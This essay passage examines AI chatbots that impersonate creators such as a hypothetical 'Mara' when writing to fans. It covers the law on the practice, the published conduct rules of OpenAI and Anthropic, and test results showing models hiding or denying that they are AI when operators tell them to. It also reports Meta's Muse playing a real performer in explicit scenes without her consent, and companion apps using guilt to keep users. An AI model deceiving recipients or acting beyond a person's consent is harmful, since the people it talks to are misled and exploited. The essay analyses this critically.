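Brunner and Fry, the two subscribers who became suspicious, sued in Illinois. A US court can generally hear a claim against a company based elsewhere only if the company directed its business at the court's state and the claim arises from that business. Running a website that anyone can visit does not necessarily meet the first condition, but taking monthly payments from people in Illinois makes it easier to argue that the company targeted the state. Terms of service can also name the court that must hear any dispute.

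In lawsuits over simulated personal attention, jurisdiction may be a bigger obstacle than immunity. The complaint in *N.Z.* described chatters in the Philippines and Venezuela working for agencies that served American customers, and the company behind Botly was Australian. A subscriber in Illinois who won a judgment against an agency with no staff or money in the United States might never collect it. Mara is easier to find, so she could end up paying for a system that her agency designed and profited from most.

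### President Biden's cloned voice

The penalties are clearer when the person imitated did not consent. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their votes for November. The political consultant Steve Kramer had commissioned the recording from a magician, who made it with AI voice-cloning software.

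The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, fined Kramer $6 million. Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

Even in this case, the fine depended on more than the cloned voice. Kramer had broken a law against falsifying caller ID, because the calls displayed the number of a well-known local Democrat. That law would not have applied if Biden's own campaign had made the calls from its own number, even if many voters thought the president himself was calling.

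In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need a person's consent before using one to ring a mobile phone, even if the voice belongs to the candidate paying for the call. Calls like the ones Indian candidates authorised in 2024 would need that consent in the United States, but a voter who had agreed to automated calls could still think a particular call was personal.

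### Nobody has to say whether Mara read it

Suppose Mara's agency now shows every subscriber a clear notice before the first message: "You're chatting with an AI, not a human. Mara has approved it." The table gives the likely result under the main rules.

| Rule | Is the notice enough? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for written messages | Probably, though some subscribers may need reminders |
| California's bot law | Yes |
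| California's SB 243, for adults | Yes |
| New York's companion law | Yes, if the agency repeats it as often as required |
| FTC impersonation rule | The rule probably doesn't apply, because Mara agreed |
| General bans on deceptive selling in the US and EU | It depends on what subscribers still believe and whether it affects what they spend |

The notice leaves out that Mara doesn't read the messages, so a subscriber may still think she does. The first five rules wouldn't address that belief, because they cover whether he knows about the AI or whether Mara agreed to the use of her name. The general bans on deception might apply if the agency had encouraged the belief to sell him something.

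The AI rules also stop applying if the agency replaces the software with human chatters. A human would then be writing the messages, as the subscriber believes, but the subscriber would still be wrong to think that Mara was paying attention. The old law of deception, though rather vague, therefore fits the practice better than most of the new laws written for AI.

A legislature could prohibit sellers from falsely claiming or implying that a named person had read or answered a customer's message. It would have to decide how to treat secretaries who sign letters for their employers and political staff who answer constituents for free. But breaches might be easier to prove than secret use of AI, because a messaging system can record whether the named person opened the conversation.

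## What aligned behaviour would require of the AI system

Mara's messaging system may record whether she opened a fan's message, but the language model that answers him usually doesn't have access to that record. It replies using only the agency's instructions, the chat history and the fan's latest message. How it treats him depends largely on how its developer trained it to act on such limited information. An aligned model, in a broad sense, acts in ways that the people it serves and the people it affects have good reason to accept, but in Mara's case those people want different things.

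### Four interests and two arrangements

The developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model and is responsible for its behaviour in every product. The operator, Mara's agency, pays to use the model and wants sales. Mara is the apparent sender and bears the consequences of whatever the model tells people in her name. The recipient wants to know who is talking to him, and he knows less about the arrangement than the other three.

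An AI system should usually follow its operator's instructions. A business that wants its model to discuss only songs and tour dates shouldn't have to explain why. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, resolves conflicts by ranking instructions. "Root" rules rank highest, and no operator or user can override them. System rules, which only OpenAI can set, rank second, followed by instructions from the operator (which OpenAI calls the developer), instructions from the user, and guidelines that context alone can override. Text quoted in a message has no authority by default.

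A fan's place in this ranking depends on how the agency connects the software. Suppose Mara reads his letter, pastes it into a drafting tool, explains what she wants to tell him, and checks the result before sending it. She is the user, his letter is quoted material, and he is outside the conversation. If the agency instead connects the model to her inbox, the model can receive his messages as a user's. He can then give the model instructions, and the rules that protect users also protect him.

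The model's duties of honesty differ too. In a draft, "I" means Mara. The model suggests the words, but she makes the claim by sending them, and she knows whether it is true. If she tells the model that she read the letter on a train, it can write "I read your letter on the train". It shouldn't make up such a detail, and it should refuse to help with a lie that would seriously hurt the fan. It doesn't need to mention its role in a letter that Mara has read and made her own.

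When the model talks to the fan directly, nobody checks the sentence about the train before he reads it. The model therefore has to meet the standard of a speaker, who is responsible for the truth of what she says.

Many products fall between the two, because a chatter may approve every draft without reading it, and the model often can't tell. The *Model Spec* says that in products built on OpenAI's technology, the model "has no way of knowing" whether there is a separate end user, or what that person sees. A sensible precaution is to leave a visible gap wherever a draft needs a fact that only Mara could supply, such as what she thought when she read the letter. Mara can fill the gap in seconds. If a chatter sends the draft unread, the fan will see the gap and realise how the message was produced.

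### What the developers' rules cover

Anthropic has the firmer published rule about admitting to being AI. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. It lets operators give Claude another name and personality, but they can't have it deceive users into thinking they are talking to a person. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the rule that Claude should "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", even when playing another AI persona.

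OpenAI gives operators more freedom. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness as a user-level default, which explicit instructions can override. Operators outrank users, so it seems an operator could instruct a model to play a human. The rule against lying already had user-level authority in the February 2025 version, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, while rules on privacy and targeted political manipulation were at the top level.

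Both companies are stricter about manipulation. OpenAI commits to not allowing targeted or large-scale manipulation in any use of its models. Anthropic's constitution bars Claude from manipulating users against their own interests, and operators can't switch that protection off. Neither commitment specifies exactly when a warm sales message becomes manipulative.

In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the section discourages language or behaviour that could make people isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant, including people who treat it as a companion. Operators can't override root rules, so this one should apply when a fan talks to a clone of Mara. Under the constitution, Claude should support people who lean on it emotionally while helping them find other sources of support.

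OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced stricter principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which models should refuse to engage in sexualised role-play or help conceal harm. An update in August 2026 clarified what counts as an appropriate relationship between an AI and a teenager. These rules only help a 15-year-old fan if the system correctly identifies the fan as a teenager.

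Meta's position is known mainly from press reports. The internal rules that Reuters saw in 2025 did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be real people. In October 2026, Loupia reported in *Meta autorise son IA à envoyer des sextos* that Meta defended explicit sexual conversations in Muse, its adults-only AI agent.

None of these rules settles what a model owes a fan when it drafts messages for an absent sender. Anthropic's rule protects "a user", and the user of a drafting tool is Mara or her chatter. Anthropic also wants Claude to benefit society and avoid deceptive actions. Those aims support protecting the fan, but Claude still has to work out whether a particular draft would deceive someone it will never talk to.

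The rules about personas also focus on whether the speaker is an AI. A clone that admits to being an AI but adds that Mara reads every chat has obeyed the rule against denying it. Only a more general duty of honesty would prohibit the claim about Mara, and OpenAI treats that duty as a default. The rules give little guidance on playing a real person who has consented to some uses of her name and never considered others.

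### What models do when somebody asks

Published rules describe how a company wants its models to behave. OpenAI stresses that its document is partly a target and that its models don't yet fully match it, so it is worth testing how models behave when a person asks the question.

*RealityTest* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is the largest test so far. The researchers first gave 784 people from 49 countries imaginary conversations in five languages, and asked what they would write or say next to learn whether the other party was an AI. Only 31% of the 3,152 responses contained a direct question about this. In others, participants asked personal questions, such as whether the speaker was married, or proposed a video call. More than a third of responses contained no clear attempt to find out.

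In dating conversations, people were less direct about asking whether they were talking to a machine, probably because the question could offend a real match. A fan has a similar reason to hold back. If Mara did write to him on the night his father died, it would be ungrateful to ask whether she is a machine.

The researchers then gave 17 text models a role, such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion, with no instructions about admitting to being an AI. They asked each model direct questions from people and counted how often it clearly identified itself as an AI.

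| Model | Developer | Clearly identified itself as an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 52% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13% |

The lowest figure for a text model was 8%, and all of Google's models were among the least forthcoming. Six speech models ranged from 10% to 57%. OpenAI's models ranged from 13% to 86%, which suggests that developers can change this behaviour a great deal through training.

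The wording of the question mattered even more than the model, accounting for 26% of the variation in text compared with 18%. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 identified itself as an AI less than half the time in response to some phrasings. Models were also less likely to admit to being an AI in scenarios built around deception, such as scams, than in customer service, although people most need the answer when they are being deceived.

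The most important result for Mara's fans comes from a test in which the researchers varied the operator's instructions to the three best text models and the three best speech models.

| Operator's instructions | Clearly identified itself as an AI |
|---|---|
| No role | 75–91% |
| A role | 52–78% |
| A role, plus "Never say you are AI" | 3–27% |

Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from nearly 90% with no role to below 5% with that one added sentence. Telling models to stay in character also lowered the rates, but by less. Gressel and colleagues found the same weakness in 2025, when none of three leading models admitted to being an AI while playing a human.

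Opus 4.6 didn't necessarily break Anthropic's rule in the other 95% of cases. The researchers counted evasive replies together with false claims to be human, and a model can evade the question without denying that it is an AI. In some scenarios, the user had also knowingly chosen an AI companion, so the question might not have been sincere. But evasion does little to help a fan who wants to know whether he is talking to an AI. As a rough estimate, if 31% of doubtful fans ask directly and the model admits the truth to between 3% and 27% of them, one round of questions would inform about 1% to 8% of doubtful fans. Indirect questions might inform a few more.

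Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the rates may be out of date, but the finding about instructions has held up over several tests. *Disclosure By Design* (2026), an earlier project from the same group, ran 20 questions under 35 sets of instructions ten times each, or 7,000 text conversations per model. It also found that hostile instructions suppressed truthful answers.

An AI persona can mislead users even when nobody asks whether it is an AI. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with questions about their knowledge and expertise. In neutral conditions, the models mentioned being an AI in more than 99% of replies. When they played professionals, the average fell to 36.2%. On the first question, the rate was 35.4% for a financial adviser and 3.8% for a neurosurgeon. Explicit permission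 to mention being an AI raised the rate, but not to the neutral level. An operator whose AI imitates a television doctor could therefore get invented accounts of medical training without asking for them.

### Six requirements and the case against each

The complaint against simulated personal attention was that it gives a recipient a false belief he hasn't agreed to, which someone then profits from. It follows fairly directly that a model should correct the belief when he asks, avoid creating it, and not exploit it. Three more requirements come from his possible dependence, the rights of the person imitated, and the number of people one model talks to.

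#### Answer a sincere question truthfully

If a fan asks whether he is talking to Mara, the model should tell him the truth, because he may be deciding what to confide or spend and has no good way to find out for himself.

The best objection is that the question may be part of a fiction. A man who has chosen a romance with Mara, a character openly presented as artificial, may type "Is this really you?" because the lover in his story would ask it. A reply about language models then ruins the scene, and the model can't be sure whether he is asking in character or sincerely.

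The AI system can consider who set up the role-play. If the user did, he knows he is talking to an AI. If only the agency did, by telling the model to stay in character, that is no evidence of what he knows. When the system is unsure, wrongly deceiving someone does more harm than wrongly interrupting a role-play. Suppose 2,000 fans ask in a month whether they are talking to a real person, and 100 of them are role-playing. A truthful answer interrupts 100 role-plays, which those fans can easily resume, while a false answer deceives the other 1,900. Even if the numbers were reversed, lying would avoid 1,900 interruptions but deceive 100 people, which still seems worse.

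Most people don't ask directly whether they are talking to the real person, so the requirement to answer honestly has to cover obvious indirect versions of that question. A fan who suggests a video call is often asking it politely, and if the AI replied "My camera's broken", its answer would be as false as "Yes, it's me".

#### Claim no attention that did not occur

Most fans never ask whether an AI is writing, so honest answers alone would leave most of the false belief uncorrected. A model that speaks for Mara also shouldn't write that she read a message, remembered a birthday or worried about someone unless it has good reason to think she did. It can still be friendly. But even "Good luck with the test tomorrow" can imply her attention if the fan doesn't know an AI is writing. The conversation therefore usually needs a notice at the start as well as careful wording.

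Mara's privacy is the most serious difficulty. She may have stopped reading her messages because she is ill, or because a stalker writes to her every day, and she doesn't owe strangers an account of her habits. Businesses also have fair reasons to keep their instructions and suppliers confidential.

But the model can protect all of that without pretending. It can tell a fan that it is an AI and can't discuss Mara's private life. He then knows not to assume she is reading his letters, but doesn't learn why she isn't. Her right to privacy lets her keep quiet about her day, but doesn't entitle her to have fans believe something false about it. If the model doesn't know whether she reads the chats, it should say so.

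#### Do not use closeness to extract money or secrets

If a fan feels close to Mara because he is mistaken about who is writing, a request that relies on that closeness exploits his mistake. The model shouldn't suggest that buying a video would prove his loyalty, or ask about his divorce in order to sell to him later. It also shouldn't use guilt to keep him from leaving, as companion apps already do when users say goodbye.

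The requirement leaves the agency free to announce a video, describe it honestly and state its price. The agency will reply that selling videos is its business, and it is right about ordinary selling. Friendly staff have always sold more than rude ones, and a model that apologised for every offer would be useless.

A useful test is whether the request would still make sense if the fan could see the instructions behind it. "There's a new video for $30" passes, but "It would mean so much to me" fails if nobody will notice whether he buys it. A question about his dog passes if the model asks it to continue a conversation he enjoys, but fails if the agency wants the answer for a sales file. Under a similar check in Anthropic's constitution, something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

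OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. An agency that builds on OpenAI's models has made no such promise, and its income may depend on optimising for revenue and time on the site.

#### Respond to signs of distress or dependence

The model may be the only party that reads what the fan writes. Suppose he tells Mara, who never opens the chat, that he can't see the point of going on. If the model keeps flirting, nobody responds to his distress. It should ask about his safety and direct him to people who can help. If he has stopped seeing friends so he can be home for her messages, the model should stop encouraging him to do so.

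This requirement seems to require the AI system to monitor intimate conversations for signs of illness. An agency that learns which fans are desperate could also use that information to sell to them. The system would also often be wrong. If 1% of 100,000 fans were in serious distress, and the system detected 90% of them but wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would flag 900 fans correctly and 4,950 wrongly.

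| | Fans | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In serious distress | 1,000 | 900 |
| Not in serious distress | 99,000 | 4,950 |

In this invented example, only about 15% of the flagged fans would be in serious distress, so the model shouldn't lock accounts or call the police on suspicion. It should respond in a way that does little harm if it is mistaken, such as asking a kind question and giving a helpline number. It can do this within the conversation, without sending a report to the agency. The privacy objection is therefore a good reason to restrict what happens to the information, but ignoring the message wouldn't protect the fan's privacy, because the model has already read it.

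When a desperate fan writes to "Mara", the model would also do better to drop the persona and tell him plainly that Mara hasn't seen his message and that he needs to reach a person who can act. Concern from "Mara" might persuade him to ring a helpline, but it would also tie him more closely to someone who doesn't know he is in trouble.

#### Respect the imitated person's consent

Vanniall, an adult performer, had heard from fans who "practised" talking to her by using chatbots. Cole's November 2026 report describes how she tested Meta's Muse, with some help from others, by posing as a fan who wanted to rehearse meeting her at a convention. At a real event, a fan had gripped her and begun pulling her towards the bathrooms, and had let go only when she threatened to call security. She wanted to know whether the chatbot would discourage such behaviour.

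Muse agreed to play her. At first it kept the scene to a friendly meeting and refused to portray her as a woman who never says no. It also rightly refused to infer from her professional work what she would agree to in private, replying, "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay." But Muse was willing to create a "fictional" version of her that was indistinguishable from the real one.

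The role-play that followed was sexually explicit and set in public on the convention floor. The imitation accepted and escalated the fan's advances. *Meta Grants More Freedom to Chatbots Than Sex Workers (with Vanniall)* (Cole, 2026) quotes her complaint that the character never suggested stopping or going elsewhere, even though the supposed fan had asked to learn how to talk to women. Cole also tested Muse and got a similar result.

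According to Cole, Muse later admitted knowing that the scenario crossed a major line. This is weak evidence of what happened inside the model, because chatbots readily agree with criticism after the event. These few tests of one product show that a model can correctly state a principle about consent and then stop following it when somebody relabels the character, but they can't show how often this happens.

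This case wrongs the person imitated, not the recipient. Meta had faced a similar complaint in July 2026 over a tool that let anyone generate AI images of a person by tagging that person's public Instagram account. Riverfront Times' *Here’s Why Meta Killed the AI Feature That Stole Your Content* reports that Meta withdrew the tool after four days. Straight Arrow's *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature* reports that the images people had already made stayed up.

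A strict consent rule would damage legitimate fiction. Novelists and comedians have always invented dialogue for powerful people, and a president who could veto every imitation would veto satire. A nervous employee might also want to rehearse a conversation with an AI playing her manager, and the manager doesn't need to know about it.

These cases differ from Vanniall's in two ways that a model can recognise: whether the words could pass as the person's own outside the conversation, and how intimate the scene is. A satirical speech needs no permission if everyone knows it is satire. A sexual scene with an identifiable living person requires that person's permission, and changing her name doesn't remove that requirement if every other detail still points to her.

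When an AI clone writes to real fans, the person it imitates must have consented to the specific kinds of conversation it has. The model usually can't verify this consent and has to rely on the operator's word, but it can detect when a request goes beyond what the operator has described. If an agency reports that Mara, a musician, agreed to let her clone talk about her music, her consent doesn't cover a political endorsement or a sexual conversation. Where the instructions are unclear, the model should interpret her consent narrowly.

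#### Choose each reply as a policy for millions of conversations

A model that writes "I'm waiting up for you" to one user will write something similar wherever the circumstances look the same, so it is in effect choosing a rule, whereas a human chatter who writes it is deciding about one man. When a rule covers enough conversations, even rare harms become almost certain. Suppose one such message in 100,000 leads a confused person to set out at night to meet someone who isn't there. A chatter who sends 25,000 in a year has about a one in five chance of causing that at least once, while a model that sends ten million in a month would cause it about 100 times.

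Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, Anthropic's constitution recommends that it imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message and look for the best response to all of them. The people asking "Is this really you?" could include those enjoying a story, customers considering a refund, and confused people like Thongbue Wongbandue, the retiree who wrote to "Big sis Billie".

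Applied carelessly, this requirement would produce a model that refuses almost everything. Among ten million people, someone will misread any friendly sentence, so a model that guarded against every possible misreading could hardly even wish a fan good night. Lonely people would lose company that does them good, and operators would switch to models with fewer safeguards.

But refusing is also a policy, and its harms grow with scale in the same way. A widower who mentions his wife and gets a warning about artificial relationships is worse off, as are the thousands like him. The model should weigh both kinds of harm and respond to evidence in the conversation. Wongbandue mentioned a stroke and confusion, which most users don't, so a model could have spoken much more plainly to him without lecturing everyone else. Scale is a strong reason to avoid false statements that could lead someone to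 leave the house, but almost no reason to avoid warmth.

### "Is this really you?"

Suppose a fan of Mara's wrote to her last week about his father's death, and the account replied, "I've been thinking about you since you told me about your dad." Tonight the account offers him a video for $30. He asks, "Is this really you?" The agency has instructed the model never to admit that it is an AI.

| Policy | Reply | What he may still believe |
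|---|---|---|
| Compliant | "Of course it's me! Who else would remember your dad?" | Mara read his letter, thought about him and is writing now |
| Minimally honest | "I'm an AI that chats with fans for Mara." | Mara read his letter, and the AI passed on her thoughts |
| Fully honest | "No, I'm an AI. Mara hasn't read your messages, so what I wrote about thinking of you wasn't true. I'm sorry. She approved how I talk, but she won't see this." | Little that is false about who has read what |

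The reply that follows the agency's instruction fails the first three requirements. It uses his father's death as proof of identity, shortly before he decides whether to buy.

The minimally honest reply would satisfy Anthropic's rule against denying being an AI, and probably most disclosure laws if it came early enough. But it would leave the cruellest part of the deception in place, because he may well conclude that Mara grieved with him a little and was just too busy to type, and buy the video to thank her.

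The fully honest reply costs the agency the most and may hurt him badly. The model should still give it tonight, because he has asked tonight and each further message would give him more to regret, though one could argue that a bereaved man should hear it on another evening. The model can be gentle, ask whether he has someone to talk to, and wait until later to mention the video, which it can truthfully say Mara filmed. Once he knows the truth, he can choose whether to carry on with an AI that sounds like her.

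To give this reply, the model has to disobey one instruction. It can follow the rest, such as keeping to Mara's manner in ordinary conversation and not naming the company that supplied the software. The agency may not have told the model that Mara doesn't read the messages. If it hasn't, the model should instead write, "I don't know whether Mara has read your messages, and you shouldn't assume she has."

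*RealityTest* suggests that a fan in his position would probably not have asked so directly. Under a fully honest policy, the system would have told him about the AI before he wrote about his father, and it would never have generated the sentence about thinking of him.
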